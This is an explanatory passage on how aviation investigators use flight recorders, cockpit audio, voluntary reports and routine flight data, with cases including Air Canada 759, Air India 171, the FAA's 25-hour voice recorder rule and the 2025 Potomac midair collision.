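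### Why no court reviewed the finding

Gibson petitioned the NTSB in 1991 to reconsider, and ALPA and TWA also filed petitions. He twice asked a federal appeals court in Washington to make the NTSB respond. Both requests failed, but the NTSB rejected his petition in May 1995, before the court ruled on the second. According to Learmount, two 737 crashes with unexplained rolls, United 585 and USAir 427, had by then given Gibson new hope of a hearing. The crashes made a control failure easier to imagine, but because they involved a different type of aircraft, they did not show that one had happened over Michigan.

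Gibson then took the rejection to another appeals court. The Ninth Circuit's *H.G. Gibson, Petitioner, v. National Transportation Safety Board, Respondent* (1997) dismissed the case without considering who was right, because the court could review only "orders" of the NTSB, meaning decisions with definite legal consequences. An accident report has no such consequences, since the NTSB does not decide anyone's rights or liabilities and the law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Refusing to change a report therefore has none either.

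The court in Washington took the same view in 2015, in a case described by the law firm Holland & Knight (2015). A student pilot and four other students had died in a 2006 crash that the NTSB blamed on the pilot. The pilot's father hired engineers who concluded that another aircraft had probably interfered with the flight. The NTSB refused to reopen the case, and the father lost in court. The rule that keeps accident findings from being used as verdicts against pilots also prevents pilots from challenging those findings in court.

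### Air Canada 759

Shortly before midnight on 7 July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus A320 with 140 people aboard approached San Francisco from Toronto. The tower had cleared it to land on runway 28R, but it lined up with the parallel taxiway C, where four airliners were waiting to take off. The A320 passed 100 feet above the first and about 60 feet above the second before it climbed away. It landed safely on its second approach.

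By the time Air Canada's managers understood how serious the event was, the voice recorder had overwritten the approach. The aircraft had stayed overnight in San Francisco and made three flights totalling more than 12 hours the next day, according to Government Technology's *'Critical' Evidence from SFO Near-Collision Erased Due to Outdated Tech*. The NTSB learned of the event on 9 July, about 46 hours after it happened. Its spokesman said the rules had not required the airline to report it. Press coverage summarised in AIAA's *NTSB Report Calls For Faster Reporting Of Aviation Incidents* (2018) said the pilots had been slow to tell their superiors.

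Investigators still had the flight data and the tower's radio recording, and both pilots were alive to be interviewed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit aviation safety body, the radio recording includes the crew's question about lights on the runway and the controller's answer that nobody else was on it. Moments later, a pilot waiting on the taxiway asked, "Where is that guy going?" The flight data showed that the pilots added power two seconds before the controller told them to climb, contrary to an early press account that they climbed only after his order.

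The interviews explained much of the mistake. The other runway, 28L, had closed at 23:00 and its lights were off. The pilots expected two lit runways and planned to land on the right-hand one, so they took 28R for 28L and the taxiway for 28R. The captain had never seen 28L dark. The approach procedure required the first officer to manually enter a radio frequency that would have given the pilots guidance to the correct runway. He said he "must have missed" the page for entering it. Both pilots said they never saw the aircraft on the taxiway. The captain said he broke off the landing because "things were not adding up".

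Their memories failed or changed on other points. About a week after the flight, the captain said he had seen the notice about the closed runway, and the first officer could not recall whether he had. Several weeks later, the captain said they had discussed the notice in Toronto but had given it little weight because they expected to land before the runway closed. Neither could remember whether they had mentioned the closure in their approach briefing. The captain also said that he had begun to climb at the same moment the first officer called for it.

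A voice recording could probably have settled some of these questions. It might have shown whether the briefing included the closure, which pilot first doubted the approach, and whether the call from the taxiway influenced them. Without one, the NTSB still determined that the probable cause was the crew mistaking the taxiway for the runway because they were unaware of the closure. Its spokesman had said during the investigation that a voice recording was "an added bonus" and that investigators often manage without one. Jim Hall, a former NTSB chairman, called the missing conversation critical. Both views are reasonable, because the interviews and flight data were enough to establish what went wrong, but investigators had no direct evidence of how the two pilots worked together, how tired they were or how they made their decision.

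### From 30 minutes to 25 hours

The first compulsory voice recorders kept 30 minutes of sound, and the American minimum later rose to two hours. The FAA rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (February 2026) raises it to 25 hours for newly built aircraft. Air Canada 759 prompted the NTSB to ask for this change in 2018.

A crash that destroys an aircraft usually preserves the voice recording, because the recorder loses power. After a lesser event, the recorder keeps running and can overwrite the relevant sound unless someone switches it off. In 2002 a FedEx cargo aircraft had a flight control malfunction while approaching Subic Bay in the Philippines. Its recorder ran for at least 90 minutes more, until the captain went back and asked mechanics to pull the circuit breaker. The NTSB wanted the FAA to make airlines add switching off the recorder to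 a checklist, but the FAA only advised them to. Werfelman (2018) reports in *A Boost for CVRs* that the NTSB then investigated 14 more events in which the recorder had kept running and overwritten the relevant sound.

The NTSB's 2018 request listed 34 events. In 17 of them the aircraft stayed in use afterwards, and in the other 17 the recorder overwrote the event before the flight ended. Eleven of the second group were turbulence encounters. That group also included Northwest Airlines flight 188, which flew past its destination, Minneapolis, in 2009 after its pilots had been out of radio contact for 77 minutes. The pilots had been distracted by conversation and other activities unrelated to flying. The recorder held 30 minutes, and the aircraft flew for another 131 minutes after the pilots realised where they were, so investigators could not establish how the distraction began or why it lasted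 so long.

The NTSB (2024) counted at least 14 more investigations since 2018 that overwriting had hampered, which makes 48 in all. Seven involved runway incursions in 2023, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person was on a runway when it should not have been. Another involved the Alaska Airlines 737 MAX that suddenly lost cabin pressure in January 2024.

A 25-hour recorder would not have saved every one of these recordings. In Austin in 2013, the NTSB learned of a loss of control during take-off four days after it happened. Whether such a recorder would have saved the Air Canada 759 recording depends on how long the aircraft had electrical power during the 46 hours, because the recorder runs only when it has power. Whether any recording survives depends on how soon someone realises that it matters, and the same is true of AI agents' action logs that are kept for a limited period.

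The FAA rule applies to aircraft already required to carry a voice recorder. Congress had set the earliest deadline in a 2024 law, which also covers existing airliners.

| Aircraft | Deadline for 25-hour recorder |
|---|---|
| New airline aircraft, and other new transport aircraft with 30 or more seats | If built from 16 May 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of at least 59,525 pounds, with 29 or fewer seats | If built from 2 February 2027 |
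| New lighter aircraft outside the first group | If built from 2 February 2029 |
| Existing airliners covered by the 2024 law | Refit by 16 May 2030 |

European rules and ICAO's standard have required 25 hours of voice recording on large new aircraft since 2021, so manufacturers already make the recorders. The FAA puts the extra cost at no more than $5,209 per aircraft, or $69.7 million in total over 20 years, discounted at 7 percent a year. It could not estimate how many accidents the longer recordings would prevent, but it calculated that preventing about five deaths in 20 years would cover the cost, at the government's value of $13.7 million per life.

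The NTSB also wanted airlines to refit their existing aircraft, which can fly for more than 40 years. The FAA left this out of its rule. It estimated that refitting 23,273 aircraft at about $25,000 per recorder would cost $582 million, compared with $151 million for new aircraft before discounting. The NTSB had counted only about 13,500 aircraft, because it excluded those that do not also need a flight data recorder, and it argued that mechanics could swap the units during routine maintenance. Congress settled much of the dispute for airliners by setting the 2030 deadline, but the FAA rule still allows two-hour recorders on older business jets and other aircraft that the law does not cover.

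### Who may hear the recording

Gibson erased tapes because of a fear that many pilots still have. Of the 114 comments that the FAA received on the 25-hour rule, 37 raised privacy. Pilots' unions warned that recordings could leak, and that employers or prosecutors could use them to punish crews. Some pilots pointed out that a 25-hour recording would include earlier flights unrelated to the event, and perhaps conversations of crews who had done nothing wrong. Others feared that pilots would speak less freely in the cockpit, which could cause accidents because pilots catch each other's mistakes by talking. Pilots make similar objections to cockpit cameras.

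In January 2000 an American television network broadcast part of the leaked voice recording from the 1995 crash of an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia, and the NTSB's chairman condemned the broadcast. A law firm's commentary, *NTSB Chairman Fails to Understand Why Privacy … Deters Safety* (2000), disagreed, arguing that the tape exposed serious failures by the crew and that secrecy made flying less safe.

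The U.S. Code forbids the NTSB to release any part of a cockpit recording to the public, but makes an exception for written transcripts. The Code's section *Discovery and use of cockpit and surface vehicle recordings and transcripts* generally bars people in a lawsuit from demanding parts of a transcript that the NTSB has not published. These limits apply in the United States. The Independent Pilots Association, a union, told the FAA that other countries have used voice recordings in criminal cases.

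The FAA answered that its regulations forbid it to use the recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences, however long the recordings are, and that nobody had reported it misusing one. It judged that the benefit to investigations outweighed the privacy risk from recordings it holds. But it has no power over what an airline does with its own recordings, and it told pilots to take that concern to their employers. This does little to address the unions' fear of discipline. The NTSB's 2024 letter may have added to that fear by suggesting that airlines could learn from reviewing cockpit recordings themselves, provided that they did not punish anyone for what they heard.

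## Air India 171, 2025: recordings with no surviving crew

Air India flight 171, a Boeing 787-8, left Ahmedabad for London Gatwick on 12 June 2025 and hit a medical college hostel about half a minute after take-off. One passenger survived out of the 242 people aboard, and 19 people died on the ground. Investigators had a recording of what the pilots said in the cockpit, which they had lacked after the TWA dive and the San Francisco near miss, but this time they could not question the pilots because both had died.

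The engines lost their fuel supply because both fuel control switches went from RUN to CUTOFF seconds after take-off. By early December 2026, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) had not published a final report, and no official report had established why the switches changed. The main public evidence is still the AAIB's *Preliminary Report* (2025), published a month after the crash. India's Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) told Parliament that the preliminary report contains no conclusion.

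### Thirty-two seconds

The 787 carries two identical recorders, one near the nose and one in the tail, and each stores both flight data and cockpit audio. The crash damaged the tail recorder too badly for a normal download. The forward recorder has its own backup power supply, a feature investigators requested after Swissair 111. Technicians mounted its memory in an undamaged unit borrowed from the NTSB and recovered 49 hours of flight data and two hours of audio.

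The fuel control switches sit just below the thrust levers, one for each engine. Pilots normally use them only to start and shut down the engines on the ground. The times below come from the recorder and from air traffic control.

| Time (UTC) | Seconds after lift-off | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 08:08:39 | 0 | The aircraft leaves the runway |
| 08:08:42 | 3 | Airspeed peaks at 180 knots. Immediately afterwards the two switches go from RUN to CUTOFF, one second apart |
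| 08:08:47 | 8 | Both engines are now below idle speed. An emergency turbine in the airflow starts to supply hydraulic power |
| 08:08:52 | 13 | The engine 1 switch returns to RUN |
| 08:08:56 | 17 | The engine 2 switch returns to RUN |
| 08:09:05 | 26 | One of the pilots transmits a Mayday call |
| 08:09:11 | 32 | The recording ends |

When a fuel switch returns to RUN in flight, the engine's computer restores fuel and ignition automatically. Rising exhaust temperatures showed that both engines relit. Engine 1 stopped slowing and began to recover, but engine 2 kept slowing even though its computer repeatedly added fuel. The aircraft was too low for either engine to help.

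Without the flight recorder, the wreckage would have misled investigators. They found both thrust levers near idle, but according to the recorder, the levers had stayed at take-off power until the impact, so the crash had presumably moved them. They also found both fuel switches in RUN, which gave no sign that anything had interrupted the fuel.

### What the data and the audio can establish

The data come close to establishing what the switches did. Both changed to CUTOFF, the engines ran down as they would without fuel, and both switches changed back. But the recorder stores an electrical signal that represents a switch's position, and a wiring fault might in principle change that signal, and shut off the fuel, without the lever moving. The AAIB wrote that the switches "transitioned", which leaves open whether a person or a fault caused the change and whether the switches physically moved.

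The one-second gap is also less exact than it looks, because the AAIB did not state how often the recorder reads the switches. If it reads both once a second, two changes on either side of a reading will appear one second apart, whether the real gap was a tenth of a second or nearly two seconds. The real gap matters because a single knock or electrical fault might affect both switches almost at once, while a person moving them one after the other would usually need longer.

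Investigators have to look to the cockpit audio for evidence of who or what moved the fuel switches. The AAIB paraphrased the pilots' exchange rather than publishing their words. In its account, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not. The report does not give the time of the exchange or identify the speakers.

At least one pilot, then, noticed the loss of fuel and believed his colleague had caused it. The exchange fits several sequences of events. The pilot who denied moving the switches may have moved them and lied, or moved them without realising it. The pilot who asked may have moved them himself. It is also possible that neither moved them, and that the one who asked saw the effects of a fault and assumed his colleague was responsible. The co-pilot was flying and the captain was monitoring, which suggests where each man's hands should have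 been but does not show where they were.

The full recording may narrow this further than the paraphrase does. The separate headset channels may identify the speaker, although on backup power the forward recorder receives sound only from the cockpit area microphone. Clicks as the switches crossed their stops would be good evidence that the levers physically moved, but the preliminary report does not mention any.

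If a pilot moved the switches, neither kind of recording can establish why. The NTSB had both flight data and cockpit sound from EgyptAir flight 990, which crashed into the Atlantic in 1999, killing all 217 people aboard. In 2002 it attributed the crash to the relief first officer's control inputs but did not determine his reason. Egypt's authorities rejected the finding and argued for a mechanical failure.

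### Deliberate act, mistake or fault

The theory of a deliberate act comes mainly from American officials. Reuters reported in 2025 that, in their early assessment, the cockpit dialogue supported the view that one of the pilots had cut the fuel, according to The Express Tribune's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026). The AAIB replied at the time that it was too early for definite conclusions. The design of the fuel switches gives the theory some support, because a pilot has to pull each one up before moving it, and brackets on either side guard against accidental contact. But outsiders cannot check the officials' assessment against the recording.

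Few people have publicly argued that a pilot cut off the fuel by mistake, but pilots have done so before. In 1987 the crew of a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 cut the fuel to both engines shortly after leaving Los Angeles, while reaching for other engine controls, and restarted them in time. On the Air India flight the switches changed at about the time a crew would normally raise the landing gear, and investigators found the gear lever still down. This could suggest that a pilot reached for the wrong control, although the two controls look and move differently. It could equally mean that the emergency began before anyone got to the gear. Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, ruled out accidental movement in July 2025, according to the German news site aero.de in *Indien* (2026). He also said he was very confident that the fuel control unit had no mechanical fault. The investigation was then a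 month old and still examining parts, and the FAA had certified the aircraft.

People who suspect a fault in the aircraft can point to a 2018 FAA bulletin. Operators of Boeing 737s had found fuel control switches installed with the locking feature disengaged, and the 787 that crashed had switches of a similar design. The FAA advised airlines to inspect the switches but did not require it, and Air India told the AAIB that it had not inspected them. However, mechanics had replaced the module around the thrust levers in 2019 and 2023 for unrelated reasons, and nobody had reported a defect in the switches since. A disengaged lock would also make a switch easier to move by accident, but it would not explain what moved both switches.

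An electrical fault would not require anyone to have moved the fuel switches. The Week's *Die another day* (2026) describes persistent suspicion of the 787's computer systems and the unintended commands they might issue. Critics have also pointed to airport camera footage in which the emergency turbine is already out just after lift-off. The turbine deploys when an aircraft loses its main power, so if it dropped before the switches changed, the power loss came first. The AAIB published a picture from the footage without a time, so outsiders cannot tell whether the turbine deployed before the switches changed.

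In July 2026 the Indian government told Parliament that tests had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism of a 787 fuel switch. The tests followed an alert from the pilot of a London to Bengaluru flight in February 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026), so they concerned a different aircraft from the one that crashed. Some reports, including the news agency IANS's *Air India Crash* (2026), mistook the switch for the crashed aircraft's. Boeing examined the switch, and India's regulator sent a team to the company's Seattle facility, according to Hindustan Times' *No abnormality found in fuel control switch of Boeing 787 fleet* (2026). The result is reassuring about the design but is very weak evidence about the switches on flight 171.

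### Families, pilots and the Supreme Court

AAIB officials visited the captain's father at home and, he said, implied that his son had cut the fuel. He then petitioned India's Supreme Court for an independent investigation. A charity, the Safety Matters Foundation, and a law student also filed petitions. *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages': Centre tells SC* (Mohanty, 2026) reports the petitioners' argument that nobody can trust the inquiry without independent access to the voice recording. The AAIB answers that an "absolute statutory prohibition" stops it from giving the recording to any outside committee or to the public. The rules are meant to protect pilots' conversations, but they also prevent the captain's family from using the recording to defend him.

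Some of the distrust concerns the companies involved. Engineers from Boeing and from GE, which made the engines, are advising the investigation, as Annex 13 allows. An interviewee in *AI 171 Crash* (Zore, 2026) said many people feel the AAIB is under pressure not to implicate either company. This suspicion about motives is not evidence of whether the switches or the wiring failed.

In a court filing in July 2026, the AAIB described its search for evidence beyond the recorders. It had interviewed other 787 pilots, crew members who had flown with the two men, the staff who prepared the aircraft and the controllers on duty. It had also conducted a psychological autopsy, which reconstructs a dead person's state of mind from records and from people who knew them. The filing did not identify the subject. Such a study depends on relatives and colleagues speaking freely, and the AAIB complained that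 media stories blaming the pilots had made some witnesses "restrictive and non-responsive". The leaked assessment of the audio may therefore have damaged the evidence about state of mind, which the audio cannot establish.

The AAIB was also still waiting for an analysis of data that investigators had retrieved from an engine monitoring unit in late May, almost a year after the crash. At a hearing on 28 July, the government said that investigators had run four simulation tests requested by one of the petitioners, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026). The government also agreed that the Federation of Indian Pilots could submit its views, which the AAIB would consider if it found this necessary. Gajara's *AI-171 Crash* describes how a pilots' body had earlier opposed releasing an interim report on the first anniversary, fearing that partial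 findings would cause confusion.

The government promised the court a sealed draft of the final report in early October. On 18 November its lawyer, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, said the investigation was at its "fag end" and obtained a further adjournment of two to three weeks, citing international protocols. The United States is among the countries due to comment on the draft before publication.

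### Cockpit cameras

A camera above the pilots might have shown whether someone touched the switches, and who. In 2000, partly because of EgyptAir 990, the NTSB asked for crash-protected image recorders on airliners. It wanted them to hold two hours of colour pictures covering the whole cockpit, including each control and every action the crew took. The NTSB repeated the request in 2015.

On flight 171, images could have distinguished a fault from a human action within minutes of the download, if the camera, like the area microphone, had backup power. They might also have helped distinguish a mistake from a deliberate act, for instance by showing a pilot looking at the switches or reaching for something else. Investigators would still have had to infer intent, because a confused pilot and a determined one can make the same movement. Willie Walsh, a former pilot who then headed IATA, the airlines'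 trade association, said in July 2025 that video would quite possibly have helped the investigators significantly.

Some helicopters already carry cameras. The American manufacturer Robinson installs them at the factory, and Australian investigators used video from one of its helicopters to show that a pilot who died in a crash had spent much of the flight using a phone, eating and drinking, none of which would have left a clear trace in flight data.

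Pilots' unions object to cockpit cameras as an intrusion and also doubt their benefit. ALPA argues that regulators would improve safety more by recording better data. The Allied Pilots Association, which represents American Airlines' pilots, says investigators already have enough information to find the cause of an accident. Flight 171 is a difficult case for that argument, because investigators identified the switches from the data within weeks, but the dispute over who or what moved them has lasted more than a year. The final report may still resolve it without cockpit images.

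Neither the FAA nor the European Union's regulator requires cockpit cameras on airliners. ICAO's standards come closest. For large aircraft types whose makers applied for certification in 2023 or later, they call for recording the cockpit displays and the crew's use of switches, by camera or other electronic means. In a case like this one, a recording without a camera would add little because the 787 already recorded the positions of its fuel switches, but a camera might show the hand that moved them. In India, however, the prohibition that keeps the voice recording from the petitioners also covers cockpit images, so the captain's father would still have to rely on the AAIB's description of them.

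## NASA's voluntary reports and airlines' routine flight data

In the cases so far, investigators used recorders and crews' accounts to explain a single flight. Airlines and regulators also collect both kinds of evidence from flights that end safely, to find hazards before they cause accidents. In the United States, pilots and other aviation workers send voluntary reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs, and to programmes at their own airlines. Airlines also routinely download data from their aircraft.

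The January 2025 collision of an Army helicopter and an airliner over the Potomac River in Washington is a difficult case for both kinds of record. The FAA already had years of radar data and reports that pointed to the danger, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, near Washington, when it hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early to 1,800 feet, the minimum altitude for a later part of the approach. Six weeks before, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's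 (2026) newsletter marking fifty years of the ASRS.

The FAA decided to create and fund such a system, but asked NASA to run it. The FAA recognised that pilots would not trust a programme run by the agency that could fine them or suspend their licences, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. NASA had aviation experts and no power to punish pilots. The system opened on 15 April 1976. NASA now runs a similar one for railways, and some proposals for reporting AI incidents use the ASRS as their model.

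### From report to database

A report takes about half an hour to write. Subject experts at NASA first check it for urgent hazards. If they find one, they alert an organisation that can deal with it, such as an airport or a manufacturer. They sent 36 alerts in February 2026 and have sent more than 8,150 since the system began.

Analysts then combine reports about the same event and remove anything that could directly or indirectly identify the writer. They also code each report so that researchers can search for events such as near-collisions. After a quality check, staff can retrieve a report only by a number that they cannot trace to the writer. Analysts can telephone the writer with questions only before they remove the name, a limit NASA accepts in return for the writer's trust.

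An FAA regulation, section 91.25, bars the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. A separate FAA policy protects pilots whose mistakes the agency discovers in some other way, for instance from a controller. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
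- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked the qualifications or competence to hold a licence.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in any enforcement case during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

NASA date-stamps the part of the form that carries the pilot's name and returns it. The pilot keeps it as proof of filing, and NASA has no record of who wrote the report. The FAA thus rewards prompt admissions without excusing deliberate violations. Some AI developers have tried a comparable approach by not penalising a model for what it admits.

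### What a count of reports can show

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has received over 2.3 million reports and now usually receives more than 10,000 a month. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, prepared in 2025 to renew the agency's authority to collect the reports, gives an annual figure of about 126,000. Airlines forward roughly 107,100 of these from their own programmes, so most now begin as reports to an employer.

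In February 2026 airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 reports and controllers sent 266. These counts do not measure how often each group makes mistakes, because there are more pilots than controllers, controllers have a reporting programme of their own, and the penalty waiver gives pilots a particular reason to report when they think the FAA may have noticed a violation. NASA also publishes only a selection of the reports it receives, so the public database covers only events that someone noticed and chose to report and that NASA's staff chose to publish.

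Willingness to report also changes over time. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a paper about combining accident records from many countries, cites two studies of this. Gao and colleagues analysed time series of voluntary reports and accidents in American commercial aviation and found that accidents helped to predict later reporting. Kioulepoglou and colleagues interviewed pilots operating in Greece, who gave fear of blame, stigma and career damage as reasons not to report. Reports could therefore increase after a crash, or fall after an airline punishes someone, without any change in safety.

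A small programme for charter operators had this problem in 2025. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows that monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation thought the cause might be the weather, lighter traffic, safer flying or a drop in participation. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, considered a drop in participation more likely, because NASA was still receiving a steady 11,000 reports a month. The foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* gives a full-year total of 2,079 reports, which implies an average of about 168 a month in the second half of the year, against 179 in the first. The foundation took the lower total for the year as an encouraging sign, but planned to check whether its members had tired of reporting.

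Researchers can avoid the problem by counting events without relying on reports. General Aviation News' *Researchers study near misses between airplanes and drones* (2023) describes a study that used a sensor near a major American airport to track drones within 30 miles for almost three years. The researchers compared the drones' positions with signals from aircraft and found 24 close calls: two in 2018, one in 2019, 14 in 2020 and seven in 2021. Pilots have to spot a small object and guess its distance, while the sensor also detects drones that no pilot saw. Dy and Mott (2024) similarly used surveillance data at a university airport to evaluate the FAA's database of near midair collisions. The NTSB cites their study to support its view that self-reports are unlikely to capture every event.

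But a voluntary report can reveal a hazard that nobody has thought to measure. The near miss before TWA 514 was the only one known, and a clear description of it would have been enough to warn other crews. NASA also credits the ASRS with a large part in the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from non-essential conversation during critical phases of flight.

### How airlines use routine flight data

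The crash-protected flight data recorder is awkward to read every day, so many airliners also carry a quick access recorder. It receives the same stream of data and can store over 2,000 measurements, some more often than the crash-protected recorder does. Mechanics collect the data on a memory card, or the aircraft sends it over a mobile network. The quick access recorder does not have to survive an accident, and regulators do not usually require airlines to install it. British European Airways introduced it in the 1960s to show that the automatic landing system on its Trident airliners was safe. Decades later, an elevator, the surface that pitches the nose up or down, moved without a command on a British Airways Boeing 747 flying from London to Bangkok. Data from the quick access recorder led Boeing to change a valve on every 747 in service.

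American airlines call the routine analysis of this data flight operational quality assurance (FOQA). Software flags an "event" when a measurement crosses a threshold that the airline has chosen. An airline might flag any descent faster than 1,000 feet a minute when the aircraft is less than 500 feet above the ground. Analysts discard false readings and look for patterns, such as one runway where many crews arrive too fast. These counts don't depend on whether a pilot wants to report, but they do depend on where the airline sets its thresholds, because a flight that stays just inside all of them produces no event.

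Analysts normally don't see the pilots' names. A gatekeeper, usually a pilot the union trusts, can find out who was flying and ask them privately what happened. The FAA has agreed not to use data from approved FOQA programmes to punish airlines or their staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

Airlines also learn why events happened from an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report to their own company. A committee of representatives from the airline, the union and the FAA decides whether to accept each report. The report must be timely and detailed, and any violation must be inadvertent and not grossly negligent. The committee excludes reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or intentional falsification. An accepted report cannot be the basis for discipline. Air traffic controllers have an equivalent programme, and a separate arrangement links a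 pilot's report with a controller's report of the same event.

### One approach in two kinds of evidence

In April 2024 an airline pilot reported an encounter with a helicopter on the approach along the Potomac to runway 19 at Reagan National Airport in Washington. The aircraft was ready to land when its collision-avoidance system showed the helicopter about 300 feet below. These systems issue a traffic advisory when another aircraft is near, and a resolution advisory when the pilots need to climb, descend or limit their rate of descent to avoid it. The crew received a resolution advisory to limit their descent and followed it. When the system announced that the conflict was over, the first officer steered back to the proper glide path. The pilot judged the approach stable enough to continue, and they landed.

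The pilot wrote that they never saw the helicopter and that controllers had not warned them about it. The pilot also suggested that controllers time these approaches so that airliners and helicopters would not meet on the river.

Suppose the airline's FOQA software flagged the same approach. The data would include the resolution advisory, the slower descent, the distance above the glide path and the steeper descent to regain it. An analyst could use them to check whether the approach was stable by the airline's definition, which the pilot had to judge in seconds. If the software flagged only the steep descent, the analyst might blame poor handling until they looked at the moments before it.

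The flight data would not show that the pilot had looked for the helicopter and failed to find it. It also would not show why the controller gave no warning, though a controller's report might. Neither the data nor the pilot's report would show whether the helicopter crew knew how close they had been. Nine months later, an airliner and a helicopter collided a short distance down the river.

### The collision over the Potomac

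On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk was flying south along the Potomac on Route 4, one of the FAA's charted helicopter routes around Washington. PSA Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet from Wichita, was about to land on runway 33 at Reagan National. The two collided about half a mile from the airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft.

Route 4 had a maximum altitude of 200 feet beside the airport. A helicopter at that height above the eastern riverbank would have been about 75 feet below an airliner on the correct path to runway 33, and closer if it flew further out over the water. The FAA's chart did not state how far from the bank pilots should fly. Controllers relied instead on visual separation, in which a pilot who can see another aircraft takes responsibility for staying clear of it. The causes named by the NTSB included the placement of the route, the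 FAA's failure to review it or act on warnings, and too much reliance on visual separation. The NTSB also found that the helicopter crew had not kept clear of the jet and had flown above the route's limit.

The helicopter's flight data recorder stored altitude from two sources. The first was a radio altimeter, which times radio waves as they bounce off the surface. At impact, its reading was within 10 feet of the jet's radio altitude, and investigators put the collision at 278 feet. The second was air pressure, which gave an altitude about 100 feet too low even after investigators corrected it for the day's weather.

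To find out why, they compared the pressure readings with the known heights of the places where the helicopter had landed that evening. The readings were 80 to 100 feet low there too. The Army then flew three similar helicopters and filmed their instruments with cameras on the pilots' chests. All three pressure altimeters read low. Air pushed down by the rotor raises the pressure around a helicopter's sensors, so the altimeter reads too low, and the accident helicopter's external fuel tanks added to the error. For the test flights, the Army calculated errors of 20 to 45 feet from the instrument, 50 feet from the airflow around a helicopter with those tanks, and 36 feet from the temperature. Each error was within the permitted limits, but together they exceeded 100 feet.

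The NTSB concluded that the crew had probably seen an altitude reading about 100 feet too low, and so believed they were under the 200-foot limit. The pressure reading was inaccurate, but it was good evidence of what the pilots saw. An investigator with only the radio altitude might have thought the crew had ignored the limit.

The radio calls raised a similar difficulty, because the helicopter crew did not hear everything the controller said. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the crew that a jet was "circling" to runway 33. Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the helicopter's voice recorder did not capture that word because of poor radio reception. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet. Someone in the helicopter pressed a transmit button for 0.8 seconds while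 the controller was speaking, which blocked the words "pass behind that". Investigators needed the cockpit recording to know what the crew had heard.

The helicopter's instructor pilot twice told the controller that he had the jet in sight. He answered the first call almost at once and never pointed the jet out to the other pilot, although they had discussed other aircraft earlier in the flight. At least four aircraft were probably visible as points of light in that direction, and the NTSB concluded that he had probably picked out the wrong one. The controller relied on his reports, which were wrong but apparently made in good faith.

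### The warnings the FAA already held

The NTSB used reporting systems, aircraft and radar to gather counts of encounters between airliners and helicopters near Reagan National. The sources cover different periods, so the last column gives a yearly average.

| Source | Period | Encounters | Average a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to airline programmes | Feb 2020 to Oct 2024 | 85 | 18 |
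| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011 to Aug 2023 | 26 | 2 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013 to Mar 2024 | 90 | 8 |
| Public ASRS database | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | 1 |
| Flight data: resolution advisories | 2021 to 2024 | 78 | 20 |
| Flight data: traffic advisories | 2021 to 2024 | 5,328 | 1,332 |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile, and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 15,214 | 4,681 |
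| Radar: within 1,500 feet, and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021 to Dec 2024 | 85 | 26 |

The figure of 85 appears twice by coincidence. Most of the 15,214 encounters were probably ordinary traffic, in which a helicopter pilot saw the airliner and kept clear, and the airline crew may not have noticed or had any reason to worry. The gap between 18 pilots' reports a year and nearly 4,700 encounters a year on radar therefore does not by itself show that pilots were failing to report. Radar data does not include whether the pilots were using visual separation.

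Pilots reported close calls about as often as their aircraft received resolution advisories. The NTSB did not match individual reports to advisories, so the two may concern different events. But pilots plausibly write mainly about encounters that set off an alarm. The Lion Air captain similarly logged only faults that had appeared as a message or a light in 2018.

To avoid nuisance alerts, airliners' collision-avoidance systems do not issue resolution advisories below 900 feet during a descent. Flight 5342 received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision and no further alert. FAA analysts had used data on resolution advisories to identify risks near bridges upriver and downriver, but they could not use it to identify the greatest danger, which was beside the airport. The systems do issue traffic advisories at low altitude, but about half of the airliners using Reagan National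 did not store them in their airlines' data. The rate of resolution advisories near Reagan National was 13.9 per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7, so ranking airports by that rate would have given analysts little cause for concern.

The FAA's radar data did cover the river beside the airport. After the accident, analysts used it to examine helicopter flights from January 2024 through January 2025. On the northern part of Route 4, where the collision happened, 260 of 523 flights had exceeded the altitude limit at some point. The FAA could have made the same calculation before the accident but had not done so.

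### Why the warnings did not lead to action

The FAA's Aviation Risk Identification and Assessment system automatically searched radar data for risky encounters and passed them to reviewers. It produced 874 preliminary reports for the area around Reagan National between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, even though pilots and controllers were reporting close calls in the same period. According to the NTSB, reviewers concentrated on whether anyone had broken a rule. Visual separation was within the rules, so a dangerous encounter could pass review. The voluntary reports might have led reviewers to look again, but an FAA manager said that reviewers did not normally search them.

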